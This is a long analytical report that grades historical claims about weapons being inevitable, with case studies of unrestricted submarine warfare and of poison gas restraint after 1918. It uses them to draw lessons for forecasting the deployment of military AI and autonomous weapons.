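# Claims that a weapon was inevitable: how they turned out, and what that implies for forecasting AI deployment

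## What an inevitability claim says and how to grade one

An inevitability claim is a prediction that a new weapon is certain or nearly certain to arrive or to prevail. Soldiers, ministers, scientists and campaigners made such claims about submarines, poison gas, bombers and nuclear weapons, and people now make them about artificial intelligence (AI) weapons. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) describes an "air of inevitability" surrounding expectations about AI and drone warfare. These claims matter because a government that thinks a weapon is bound to come has little reason to negotiate a ban on it and good reason to buy it early.

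The claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable can mean four different things. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, called the inevitability claim a common refrain among critics of the campaign to ban such weapons.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker expects | What would show the speaker wrong |
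|---|---|---|
| Building claim | Someone will make a working version | Nobody makes one in the period the speaker meant |
| Fielding claim | Armed forces will buy it and keep it in service | Forces never buy it, or soon retire it |
| Use claim | Someone will use it in war | Wars come and go without it |
| Dominance claim | It will decide wars, defeat every defence or make older weapons obsolete | Defences blunt it, or the older weapons stay useful |

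One weapon can satisfy some of these and not others. Carpenter's example is the laser designed to blind soldiers. Several countries had put money into such lasers when a treaty protocol banned them in 1995, before armies had used them widely. Someone who had called the building of these lasers inevitable would have been right, and someone who had said the same of their wide use in war would have been wrong. (Commenters under Carpenter's post replied that the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so that states gave up very little by signing.)

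The claims get harder to satisfy further down the table. Suppose an observer gives an 80% chance that someone builds a weapon, 80% that forces field it once it exists, 80% that someone uses it once it is in service, and 80% that it dominates once in use. The chance of fielding is then 64%, of use 51%, and of dominance 41%. Speakers who conclude that a weapon will dominate because it is feasible ignore most of the uncertainty. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian quoted by the Dupuy Institute, thought dominance rarer still. Apart from strategic nuclear weapons, he knew of no new weapon that had by itself changed the conduct of war or the balance of power. In his view, armies first had to build a new tactical system around the weapon.

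### Why people expect weapons to arrive

The usual reasoning is the race argument, which holds that restraint is pointless because a rival will build the weapon anyway. Suppose two hostile states can each build a weapon that gives an edge to whoever has it alone. Each is better off building it, whether to match a rival that builds or to gain the edge over one that refrains. Both therefore end up armed, even if both would have preferred a world without the weapon. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas described the version that people apply to AI, which holds that a developer who holds back only leaves the field to less scrupulous ones.

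The argument requires that the weapon give a real advantage and that neither side be able to check or enforce the other's promises. As people use it, it also requires that the rival be racing, which they often don't examine. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs and German interest in uranium. The United States went on to race Germany for the bomb, but Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The United States built the bomb even though the rival that was supposed to make it unavoidable did not.

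In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a version of the inevitability claim, military-economic adaptationism, that does not depend on what any leader believes. He argued that states compete for wealth and security, and that those that refuse a useful technology grow weaker than those that adopt it. In time they lose territory or influence, or copy their rivals. Competition removes the alternatives, much as natural selection does, and so pushes societies along a limited set of paths even if nobody intends the result.

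Many historians of technology resist this. Alex Roland, in *War and Technology* (2016), denied that military technologies are inevitable. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he holds that technology "opens the door" and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe can grant that every state decides, because his claim is about what happens afterwards to the states that decline the technology.

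Dafoe also limited the claim by arguing that accounts stressing human choice and accounts stressing the pull of technology can both be right, depending above all on the scale of analysis. Over centuries and across many competing states, selection has time to work, and one adopter is enough to put pressure on the rest. Within a single decade, one state may have barely begun to feel that pressure, and a budget fight or a prime minister's scruples can decide whether it adopts a weapon. Distance from rivals also makes restraint easier. Maas's examples of past restraint include the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan, whose ban on firearms he puts at 250 years, and they had few foreign enemies near enough to punish them for it.

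Statistical work fits the limited version. According to Poliscidata's summary of a study covering the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when many states shared power than when a few held most of it, and changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. So the pressure Dafoe describes is real but varies in strength. A second study applied modelling techniques from ecology to 10,000 years of history. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's summary, when one state adopted an advantageous weapon, others came under pressure to follow, but the main drivers of military technology were population size, non-military advances and geographic connection. Both studies cover technology in aggregate, so neither can be used to forecast whether a given state will field a given weapon by a given year.

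If a state abandons a weapon, a defender of adaptationism can always reply that the weapon cannot have been "useful", so no abandoned weapon ever counts against the theory. Maas noticed people doing this with past cases of restraint, assuming that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. In Critical Maas' *No True Scotland*, he warned more generally against picking historical evidence in ways that make a theory "functionally unfalsifiable". The remedy is to judge a weapon's promise by what informed people thought of it at the time, so that claims about weapons that now look foolish stay in the record.

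### Why a claim needs a date

The philosopher Bostrom (2009) made a far broader building claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, put it more simply: if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it. For example, Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed some centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

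Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort never reached it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued. Nobody can observe either failure at any particular date, because a defender can always answer that the effort has not lasted long enough. A missing invention therefore cannot refute the conjecture, though each new one supports it. Sandberg acknowledges this, writing that most disputes over whether technology could have gone differently concern fairly short spans, while the conjecture concerns the whole of history.

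A simple calculation shows why the missing date matters. Suppose the chance that someone builds a certain weapon is 2% every year. The chance that it exists within ten years is about 18%, within a century about 87%, and within two centuries about 98%. Two people who agree on these figures could still describe the weapon differently, one as inevitable and the other as unlikely within ten years. Only the second description helps a minister set next year's budget, because it includes a date.

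Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, and his co-author Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame "absurd" (quoted in Econlib, 2015). They say it rarely sounds absurd because speaker and listener share a rough timeline that neither states, but everyone forgets that timeline as years pass. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) criticizes pundits who also leave out the conditions and likelihood, so that nobody can score their forecasts.

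Vague terms also make a claim hard to grade. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share", and people still cite this as one of the worst technology predictions ever made. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* points out that the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market, which makes Ballmer badly wrong, but only 6% of all mobile phones worldwide, which makes the verdict much less clear. The words "dominate" and "obsolete" are at least as vague as "significant".

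Even if the completion conjecture is true, it supports only the first kind of claim. Bostrom himself says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### The rules and the grades

A claim enters the count only if it meets four conditions:

1. The speaker made it before the outcome.
2. A reader can check the wording.
3. The words express certainty or near-certainty.
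4. The outcome is in.

The second condition matters more than one might expect, because people drop hedges when they quote. Technology and Society quotes Einstein's letter as saying that the new phenomenon would lead to bombs, then an ellipsis, then "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". The ellipsis replaces a hedge, that such bombs were "conceivable", though "much less certain". Only the shortened version reads as an inevitability claim. Wording can also change between versions of the same work. In the 2012 abstract of their essay on robot soldiers, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield". The matching sentence in the 2013 revision, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, has such systems "entering the battlefields of the future", without "inevitably". When a famous claim turns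 out to carry a hedge, this report removes it from the count and records the removal in the account of that weapon.

Sherman Kent, who worked on American intelligence estimates in the 1950s, matched phrases to odds in *Words of Estimative Probability*, and his scale gives a usable threshold for near-certainty. "Almost certain", "virtually certain" and "all but certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6, while "probable" meant about 75%. By that threshold, "inevitable", "bound to" and a flat "will" count as claims of near-certainty, along with Kent's phrases for almost certain, but "probably", "likely" and "may" do not. Kent had found that people use such language loosely. In 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from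 20:80 to 80:20. The words are therefore an imperfect guide to what a speaker privately believed, but they are what the audience heard and acted on, and the only thing anyone can check decades later.

Each claim gets one of four grades. A claim *held* if what the speaker described happened in the period the speaker meant. It *held in part or late* if it happened only in some respects, or well after that period. It *failed* if the period ended without it. It is *open* if the period is still running. Speakers seldom give a date, so the grader has to infer one from the context, such as the war then in prospect or the programme under debate. If the context suggests no date, the claim can hold or stay open but can never fail, which biases the grading in its favour. For example, Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, summarised their thesis by saying that such weapons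 would come to the battlefield "sooner or later", which sets no date by which the claim could fail.

A grade of *held* means that the predicted event happened. It doesn't show that the event had to happen, since a weapon may arrive partly because influential people believed it would and funded it.

### Warnings

Some forecasts are meant to prevent what they describe. "Unless we act, every state will have this weapon" is a warning, and if people act on it, it will look mistaken. The sociologist Robert Merton saw the general problem in 1936. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists his five sources of unanticipated outcomes, which include predictions made public.

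The millennium bug shows how hard it can be to grade a forecast. Engineers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, but very little failed. Huber's *The Bug That Didn't Bark* treated this as a dire forecast precise enough to be "proved altogether wrong, on a date certain". *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, from Unintended Consequences, considers another reading, that years of repair work averted the disaster. That is plausible for countries that spent heavily on repairs, but it doesn't explain why little failed in the others. The argument continues even though this case has a date, a clear outcome and a rough comparison group, which weapons cases seldom have.

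Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions, which give one probability if people act and another if they do not. Few of the people who warned about weapons made predictions of this kind. This report therefore grades their warnings like other claims, by whether the feared thing happened, but tallies them separately and notes whether anyone acted to prevent it.

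Sorting them takes some judgement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states flatly that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators. Taken alone, that is an inevitability claim based on the race argument, but in context it is a warning, because the paper argues for arms control that would prevent this.

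### Which weapons, and what the choice distorts

The weapons in the count are submarines against merchant ships, poison gas after 1918, strategic bombing, the hydrogen bomb and the spread of nuclear weapons, missile defence, the neutron bomb, and pilotless aircraft. The outcome for autonomous weapons is still open. All of these cases are famous, and they are not a random sample. No one kept a register of confident statements about weapons as people made them, so the surviving ones are mostly those that later writers thought worth quoting.

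A sample of forecasts drawn from memorable quotations will contain too many failures, because writers like to quote blunders, while correct forecasts come to look obvious and fade from memory. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a long list of innovations they expected by 2000, and Richard Albright later assessed it. Among the best-rated forecasts that Open Philanthropy reproduces are the pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, which hardly sound like forecasts now. The worst-rated include long human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, which are more entertaining to quote.

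Maas describes a bias in the opposite direction. People remember dangerous weapons that exist and arms control that collapsed, but mostly forget weapons that nobody built. His examples include radiological weapons, weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, and he says many people at the time saw the development of such things as inevitable. When a weapon is forgotten, the confident claim about it tends to be forgotten too, so failed claims go missing from the sample. Nobody has measured which bias is larger, so the share of claims that held is a rough starting estimate that could be too high or too low.

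## Submarines against merchant ships, 1913 to 1945

Lord Fisher's forecast about the submarine is one of the few weapons forecasts famous for being right. In 1913 Fisher, who had run the Royal Navy as First Sea Lord until 1910, argued that submarines would sink merchant ships because a submarine could do nothing else with a merchant ship. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, did not believe that a civilised country would do this. By October 1914, German submarines were sinking merchant ships.

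### Fisher's memorandum and Churchill's reply

In May 1913 Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, asked Fisher whether submarines might make Britain's position untenable, since it was an island dependent on trade. Fisher replied with a paper that June, according to Terraine's *The U-Boat Wars, 1916-1945* (1990). The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre lists a later version that Fisher gave to the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, in February 1914.

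Fisher argued that a submarine that stops a merchant ship "has no spare hands to put a prize crew on board", cannot escort the ship into harbour, and gains little by disabling its engines. He concluded that "if the submarine is used at all against commerce, she must sink her captures". He called the method barbarous and expected it to horrify the world, but could suggest no answer except reprisals. He based his conclusion entirely on what a submarine could physically do, and did not claim to know what the German government intended.

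Churchill based his answer on what he thought governments would permit. Dovkants (2015) quotes him as "not convinced" and as saying "I do not believe this would ever be done by a civilised power". Churchill took the subject seriously enough to send a minute about a Fisher paper on submarines to three of his senior admirals on Christmas Day 1913 (Churchill Archives Centre, 1913). But Prince Louis of Battenberg, the First Sea Lord, shared his disbelief, and Terraine says most of the Admiralty did too. Terraine thinks German admirals mostly felt the same, although one German officer had calculated before the war that an effective blockade of the British Isles would take 222 submarines.

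The forecast also had a small audience. In 1918 the minister Andrew Bonar Law told the House of Commons that Fisher had given his memorandum personally to Asquith and Churchill. Nobody had submitted it to the Board of Admiralty or to the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on war planning (Hansard, 1918).

### Why a submarine could not keep the rules

Under the old rules of capture, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop it and examine its papers. The captain could then put some of his own men aboard and send the ship to port, where a court decided whether the capture was lawful. If he needed to sink the ship instead, he first had to get everyone on board to safety. A cruiser had hundreds of men, spare cabins and enough guns to deter resistance, so it could do all this at little risk.

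A submarine could do almost none of it, because it had a small crew and no room for passengers. A US Navy memorandum of 1923, reprinted in theleansubmariner's *Memorandum Number 68 Future Submarine Warfare 1923* (2017), gave the example of a troopship. The submarine could not take the soldiers aboard or ensure the safety of those who got into boats on the high seas.

Stopping a ship also meant surfacing. The US Navy's *Current Doctrine Submarines* lists vulnerability to gunfire on the surface among submarines' most serious limitations, along with low speed and short endurance underwater. A cruiser's armour could take a few hits from a merchant ship's gun, but one hole in a submarine's hull could stop it from diving. A captain who followed the rules therefore gave up invisibility, his one advantage. If he stayed submerged, he could hardly tell what ship he was looking at. Fisher had also noticed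 this, and wrote that one flag looks much like another through a periscope with the light behind it.

Armed merchant ships made compliance more dangerous for submarines. Fisher thought Britain's recent decision to arm some merchant ships was unfortunate because it gave German captains the excuse of self-defence. The Royal Navy then sent out Q-ships, merchant vessels with hidden guns and naval crews. On 20 July 1915 the German submarine U 36 met one, a shabby collier called *Prince Charles*, off the Outer Hebrides and fired a warning shot. Some of the collier's crew rowed away in a staged panic. When the submarine closed in to sink the apparently empty ship, the hidden gunners opened fire at six hundred yards, and U 36 sank with more than half its crew. Britain commissioned over two hundred Q-ships, according to Dovkants. They gave submarine captains a reason to torpedo merchant ships from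 underwater without warning.

Radio added to the danger, since a merchant ship that reported a submarine's position could bring warships, and later aircraft, while the submarine was still checking papers. In December 1939 a British captain surfaced his submarine to order the German liner *Bremen* to stop, as international law required, although he knew that enemy aircraft were nearby. The liner ignored the order.

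### What happened in the two wars

German submarines, or U-boats, began the war by attacking warships. On 20 October 1914 U 17 sank the British freighter *Glitra*, the first merchant ship sunk by a submarine in war. Six days later U 24 torpedoed a French passenger steamer without warning and killed about forty people. By then Britain was stopping ships that carried goods, including food, to Germany, and the German naval staff treated its own campaign as an answer to this. It declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone from 18 February 1915, in which its submarines would attack any vessel without warning.

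Practice lagged behind the declaration. According to Terraine, 21% of U-boat sinkings came without warning in 1915 and 29% in 1916. The share had reached 64% by May 1917, and by 1918 attack without warning was the normal method. For two years, then, German captains still warned most of their victims, so a submarine could follow at least that part of the rules when it met an unarmed ship sailing alone. Terraine says the Germans held back because they feared the reaction of neutral countries, above all the United States, and because they had few boats, never more than 17 at sea at once before 1917. The fear of neutral reaction resembles the pressure of civilised opinion that Churchill had counted on, and it did slow the change.

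Terraine thinks that submarine captains began sinking merchant ships without warning because of the nature of their work, before any order made the practice general. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff argued that unrestricted submarine warfare was the only way to end the war successfully. Germany's leaders decided on it in January 1917 and formally declared it the next month. Allied and neutral countries lost over 6.5 million tons of shipping in 1917, including 881,027 tons in April alone. Submarines sank more than 11 million tons over the whole of the First World War. The campaign also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

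After the war, diplomats tried to restore the old rules by treaty. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain wanted to abolish submarines, but the other powers refused. Elihu Root, an American delegate, instead pressed for a treaty against the German method. According to *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an article on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Root thought submarines could not obey the law of the sea because they could not help shipwrecked crews. The treaty never came into force because France did not ratify it. The London Protocol of 1936 restated the rule that a submarine must bring passengers and crew to safety before sinking a merchant ship, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

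The protocol lasted about six weeks once war came. On the first day, 3 September 1939, U 30 sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed 112 people. On 21 September the Germans ordered attacks on all ships sailing without lights in the English Channel. On 17 October they extended this to every enemy merchant ship. The protocol made an exception for ships that resisted, and the German navy applied it to all of them, on the ground that British ships were armed, were radioing reports and were attacking submarines on sight. Raeder recorded in *Report by the C. in C. of the Navy to the Fuehrer* that in October Hitler permitted submarines to torpedo without warning any merchant ship clearly identified as British or French.

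The United States abandoned the rule faster. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare", according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. The Naval Submarine League puts this four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. Peter W. Singer, who writes about future wars, draws a lesson about autonomous weapons from the fact that Americans dropped within hours a principle they had defended for a quarter of a century. The ICRC blog article, written in a personal capacity, objects that the justification was Japan's attack without a declaration of war, not military necessity alone. It also denies that new weapons follow a straight path from rejection to "inevitable acceptance".

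The planning record suggests that the decision was older than either account implies. According to *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, a study of the law of war, Professor Talbott argued in *Weapons Development, War Planning and Policy* that the US Navy had in effect chosen this kind of warfare some time before Pearl Harbor. He thought the choice followed from building long-range submarines and planning to strangle Japan's economy. A review of Joel Ira Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* likewise describes American planners who came to expect a naval war of attrition over many drafts of a war plan begun in 1906. The Japanese attack explains when the order came, and perhaps why it was easy to give, but the navy's preparations had already made it likely. American torpedoes did not work reliably until October 1943.

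Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that states at first restrained their submarines and bombers in war, but that this restraint ended once they found out how hard the agreed limits were to follow. A ban on using a weapon at all, such as the ban on gas, is at least easy to obey. A rule that only limits how a weapon is used fails when the weapon is ineffective within those limits. The submarine rule let navies attack trade with submarines, but only in a way that was likely to get them sunk. A navy at war had to lose boats, give up the campaign or break the rule, and signing the rule again in 1936 did not change those options.

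Fisher's forecast qualifies for the count. It was conditional on someone using submarines against commerce, but Germany did so within three months of going to war. It was also more than a warning, because Fisher did not think any action would prevent the result. As a claim about use, *submarines will sink merchant ships without warning* **held**, though only a minority of sinkings in the first two years came without warning.

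### Scott and the battleship

Fisher was better at predicting what submarines would do than what they would achieve. The same memorandum called the submarine "the coming type of war vessel for sea fighting" and stated that surface ships could no longer maintain or prevent a blockade. In June 1914 Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who had done much to modernise the navy's gunnery, made the case in public. *The Submarine's Part*, a press cable of 5 June, reports his view that submarines had doomed the Dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the day, as surely as motor-cars had driven horses from the streets. He said a battle fleet would be unable to put to sea or even stay safely in harbour, and he wanted the Admiralty to spend its money on submarines, seaplanes and a few fast cruisers.

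Other admirals and officials disagreed at once. *Doom of the Dreadnought* reports Admiral Bridgeman's reply that Scott had told the Admiralty nothing new except to cut shipbuilding immediately and rely on undeveloped weapons. Bridgeman allowed that such a change might come eventually. Lord Sydenham called the theory a fantastic dream. He pointed out that submarines were very vulnerable on the surface and that aeroplanes could not scout for them at night or in fog. Churchill was more open to Scott's view than he had been to Fisher's. *Submarine Menace* quotes him saying in March 1914 that the submarine's growing power brought the whole system of naval architecture under review.

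Evidence from the early months of the war was mixed. On 2 September 1914 the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion judged, in *Battleship v. Submarine*, that the submarine had not yet driven the battleship "on to the scrap heap". Less than three weeks later the German submarine U 9 sank three British cruisers in about an hour, killing nearly 1,400 men. But the cruisers were old, and the modern battle fleets still put to sea and fought each other at Jutland in 1916. British surface ships also kept up their blockade of Germany, which Fisher had said they could no longer do.

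Submarines came closest to winning a war by attacking trade, but convoys proved an effective countermeasure. The Royal Navy first sent fast destroyers to hunt for U-boats, which mostly failed because the U-boats dived. In May 1917 it returned to convoys, in which merchant ships sail together under escort, so a U-boat had to approach the escorts to reach a target. By the end of November, only 14 of the 1,815 ships in North Atlantic convoys had been lost, about 0.8%. Aircraft helped even when they sank nothing, because a U-boat that dived to hide from them became too slow to keep up with the convoy. Terraine counts only two ships lost by the end of the war from convoys with both air and naval escorts.

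The Admiralty then became overconfident. It had developed asdic (now called sonar), which finds submerged submarines by bouncing sound off them, and in 1937 its staff declared that the submarine should never again present the problem it had in 1917. But asdic could not detect a submarine on the surface, and German captains took to attacking on the surface at night. Churchill told Parliament that in the first week of the war Britain lost shipping at half the weekly rate of April 1917 (Hansard (1939)). The Allies restarted convoys immediately, yet in 1942 submarines sank over 6 million tons of shipping. The Admiralty later wrote that in the first twenty days of March 1943 the German navy came closer than ever before to cutting communications between America and Europe.

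Two months later, in May, the Allies sank 41 U-boats. They had combined radar, radio direction-finding, broken German codes and long-range aircraft, so a U-boat could no longer count on going undetected at night or on the surface. The Germans responded with boats that could stay submerged for very long periods, but too few appeared in time to affect the outcome. Terraine thinks these boats put the anti-submarine forces back close to where they had started. Neither side kept an advantage for more than a few years.

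Carrier aircraft eventually displaced the battleship, which by the Second World War they could sink from far beyond the range of its guns. Fisher partly foresaw this. He wrote after the First World War that speed and the biggest gun had been the best combination "up to the time of aircraft", but he still expected submersible ships to take over. Scott had also wanted aircraft, though mainly as scouts.

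Grading Scott's claim requires a time period, and the best guide to one is the shipbuilding programme he wanted the Admiralty to change at once. Battleships then under construction served through the war that began two months later, and navies kept ordering new ones for another generation. The claim that *submarines will make battleships obsolete*, a dominance claim, therefore **failed**. Battleships did lose their place some thirty years later, but the claim does not count as "late" because Scott had said submarines would be the cause, and they were not. Fisher's version also failed, and the count treats the two as a single claim.

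## Poison gas after 1918

The failed 1922 treaty on submarine warfare also banned poison gas, and diplomats later revived the submarine rule and the gas ban separately. The submarine rule collapsed early in the Second World War, but the gas ban held in Europe until Germany surrendered. Soldiers and scientists had confidently predicted gas warfare, and Britain had given gas masks to most of its people.

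Germany began large-scale gas warfare on 22 April 1915, when its troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. A declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread such gases, and the German army argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain retaliated with gas that September. Armies fired 66 million gas shells during the war, according to Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017). By 1918, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, field commanders could use gas shells on their own authority, and front-line soldiers had come to see gas as one nuisance among many, like rain and rats. People who expected more gas in the next war were extending a trend they had seen.

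### What people expected

Amos Fries headed the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. In *The Future of Chemical Warfare*, Fries and West (1921) wrote that gas warfare "has come to stay", that every branch of the army and navy would use it, and that its use by aircraft was "certain", though they called large-scale use from the air only probable. They also made the race argument, that Americans should not promise to give up a powerful weapon when an outlaw nation would use it against them if it saw an advantage. Fries had a stake in the prediction because he was campaigning to save his service from abolition. Literary Digest's *'Viper' Weapons* (1921) treated that campaign with scepticism.

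Six years later he went further, telling a student reporter that "Tanks and chemicals will be the determining factor in the next war", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Tanks and Chemicals Will Decide Next War*. His "chemicals" included phosphorus, which armies used for burning and smoke-screens and which he thought the most effective chemical of the last war. But he also expected poison gases to do much to decide the next one, because they killed quickly.

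The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had breathed chlorine in 1915 to test respirators, thought gas more humane than shells. In *Callinicus* (Haldane, 1925), he pointed out that mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lingers on the ground, had caused 150,000 British casualties but killed fewer than 4,000 of them. He wrote that armies would "almost certainly" try to use it to gain ground. Artillery would drench an area thirty miles long and ten miles deep with the gas for days, and tanks would then advance two or three miles a day, supported by infantry chosen for resistance to blistering. He warned that a chemist could not be impartial about the value of chemistry.

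Haldane did not share the most common fear, that bombers would gas whole cities. He based his view on a German bombardment in March 1918, which put 150,000 mustard gas shells into about twenty square miles near Cambrai, an area the size of central London. It caused 4,500 casualties, including fifty deaths. He guessed that a similar attack on Londoners with masks might cause ten times as many casualties. The same number of high-explosive shells would have damaged almost every house and killed tens of thousands. He also found that one alarming calculation had a misplaced decimal point, so it claimed that ten aeroplanes could do what would take ten thousand. He still wanted masks for Londoners, because an undefended city would tempt an enemy to attack with gas.

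The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet expected gas to be used on cities as part of the bomber offensive that he thought would win wars. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* quotes a passage in which he describes explosions, then fires, then gas that keeps anyone from reaching the stricken area. He had no faith in treaties, and according to TED's *Aerial bombing* (2014), he called a man who would accept his country's defeat rather than break one "a fool if not a patricide". In July 1927 the British MP Ellen Wilkinson, who had just heard a chemical expert speak, told the House of Commons that chemical bombs would leave cities "utterly uninhabitable".

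The experts who advised the Washington conference of 1921–22 were nearly as pessimistic about legal limits. Their subcommittee concluded that nobody could prevent research into new gases and that most limits on manufacture were impracticable. It thought governments could ban gas attacks on cities but could not limit the use of gas against enemy forces. On the day the subcommittee reported, Elihu Root still proposed a complete ban on use, and the delegates adopted it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban and extended it to bacteriological weapons. The protocol had no inspection or enforcement system, and French and British reluctance reduced it to a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

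Meanwhile governments kept preparing for gas warfare, as Sir Robert Borden, a Canadian delegate at Washington, had predicted. Schmidt reports secret intelligence that almost every signatory of the protocol was working on offensive chemical weapons. Britain's research station at Porton Down grew from 23 scientists in 1922 to 152 in 1938. The British government issued 35 million civilian masks in 1938, according to Atlas Obscura's *When Gas Masks Were an Inescapable Part of Everyday Life*. By September 1939 nearly everybody in the country had one, about 38 million people according to The National Archives' *War Gas*.

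Some people thought this excessive. The American magazine Time complained that Britain's air-raid planners had ignored the newest and best scientific advice. It cited Francis Freeth, chief research chemist of Imperial Chemical Industries, who had recommended that anyone caught in a gas attack get into a bath, smoke a pipe and laugh.

### What happened

States used gas in war again after 1918, but mostly against people who could not retaliate with it. Spain used it in Morocco in the mid-1920s. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, though it denied this at first, and reportedly dropped mustard gas on civilians and hospital patients. Japan began using gas against China in 1937. Allied intelligence knew this, but the Allied military decided not to retaliate.

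In Europe, armies used almost no poison gas on the battlefield during the Second World War, though Germany murdered Jews with it in extermination camps. The armies had ample supplies, and Britain alone produced more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the war. Britain, France and Germany had all pledged at the start to obey the Geneva Protocol, but none trusted the others to do so for long. In September 1940 Churchill, by then prime minister, ordered a study of gas retaliation against German civilians on the largest possible scale. He wrote, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply" (Air Staff, *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation*, 1940).

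By July 1944 Churchill was willing to start gas warfare. Germany was attacking London with flying bombs, and he had read a discouraging staff assessment of gas as a way to retaliate. On 6 July he told his Chiefs of Staff that he might ask them in a few weeks or months to "drench Germany with poison gas", but only if it were a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted the question studied in cold blood by sensible people, not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He thought moral objections absurd, arguing that everyone had used gas in the last war and that the bombing of cities had gone from forbidden to routine, much as skirts go from long to short.

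The planners left morality out, as Churchill had asked. They worked out a plan for every British and American long-range bomber to attack twenty German cities with phosgene, a gas that destroys the lungs, and sixty with mustard gas. Then they advised against it. Gas might help the Allied armies break through in France, but it could also slow their advance, disrupt communications and turn local civilians against them. Germany would retaliate at once, mainly against London, and might force Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas. General Ismay, one of Churchill's closest military advisers, added that the Nazi government could control a gassed population, but that "the same cannot be said for our own people". Churchill replied on 29 July that he was "not at all convinced", according to *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), but he gave way.

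Schmidt sees the episode as evidence of how close the Allies came to using gas. He also suggests that the Chiefs may have exaggerated how ready they were, to reassure Churchill while talking him out of using it. American planners working on an invasion of Japan found that they would need far more chemical munitions than they had. If the same was true in Europe, the Chiefs' great attack might not have been possible.

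### Why armies kept their gas in store

Fear of retaliation best explains who was gassed and who was spared. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, while Britain and Germany could. Churchill believed that this fear was the only reason Germany had not used gas on Britain. The American president had publicly threatened retaliation if the Axis used gas on any of the Allied nations. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* recounts that in September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to extend that threat to the gassing of Jews. Scharre and Lamberth argue more generally that armies at war hold back because they fear reprisal, not condemnation.

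But fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities, and it did not stop the use of gas once both sides could reply with it, from late 1915 onwards. They went on using it for three years. Nor does fear of retaliation easily explain why Hitler never ordered the use of gas in the spring of 1945. By then he had little left to protect, and Germany had nerve gas, about which the Allies knew almost nothing. On 23 April Allied intelligence warned that he might recklessly order the use of gas as his state collapsed.

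The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues instead that armed forces tend to use the weapons they have planned and trained around, whatever the treaties say, and that the main European armies had not built their plans around gas. The US Navy fits the same idea, since it had long prepared for a war on Japanese trade and dropped the submarine rule within hours. Haldane wrote in 1925 that about three years earlier the British army had stopped teaching every soldier to defend himself against gas, because officers "did not like that sort of thing". Churchill's complaint about psalm-singers suggests that this dislike lasted.

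This explanation describes what officers wanted better than what they could do. The Chiefs of Staff told Churchill in 1944 that Allied stocks were sufficient for a formidable attack, and Porton had run large gas exercises that May. Schmidt argues that lack of preparation would not have stopped the Allies from using gas if the military situation had required it. Churchill's pledge to "never begin" gas warfare was also conditional, since he was ready to use gas against an invading army on Britain's beaches.

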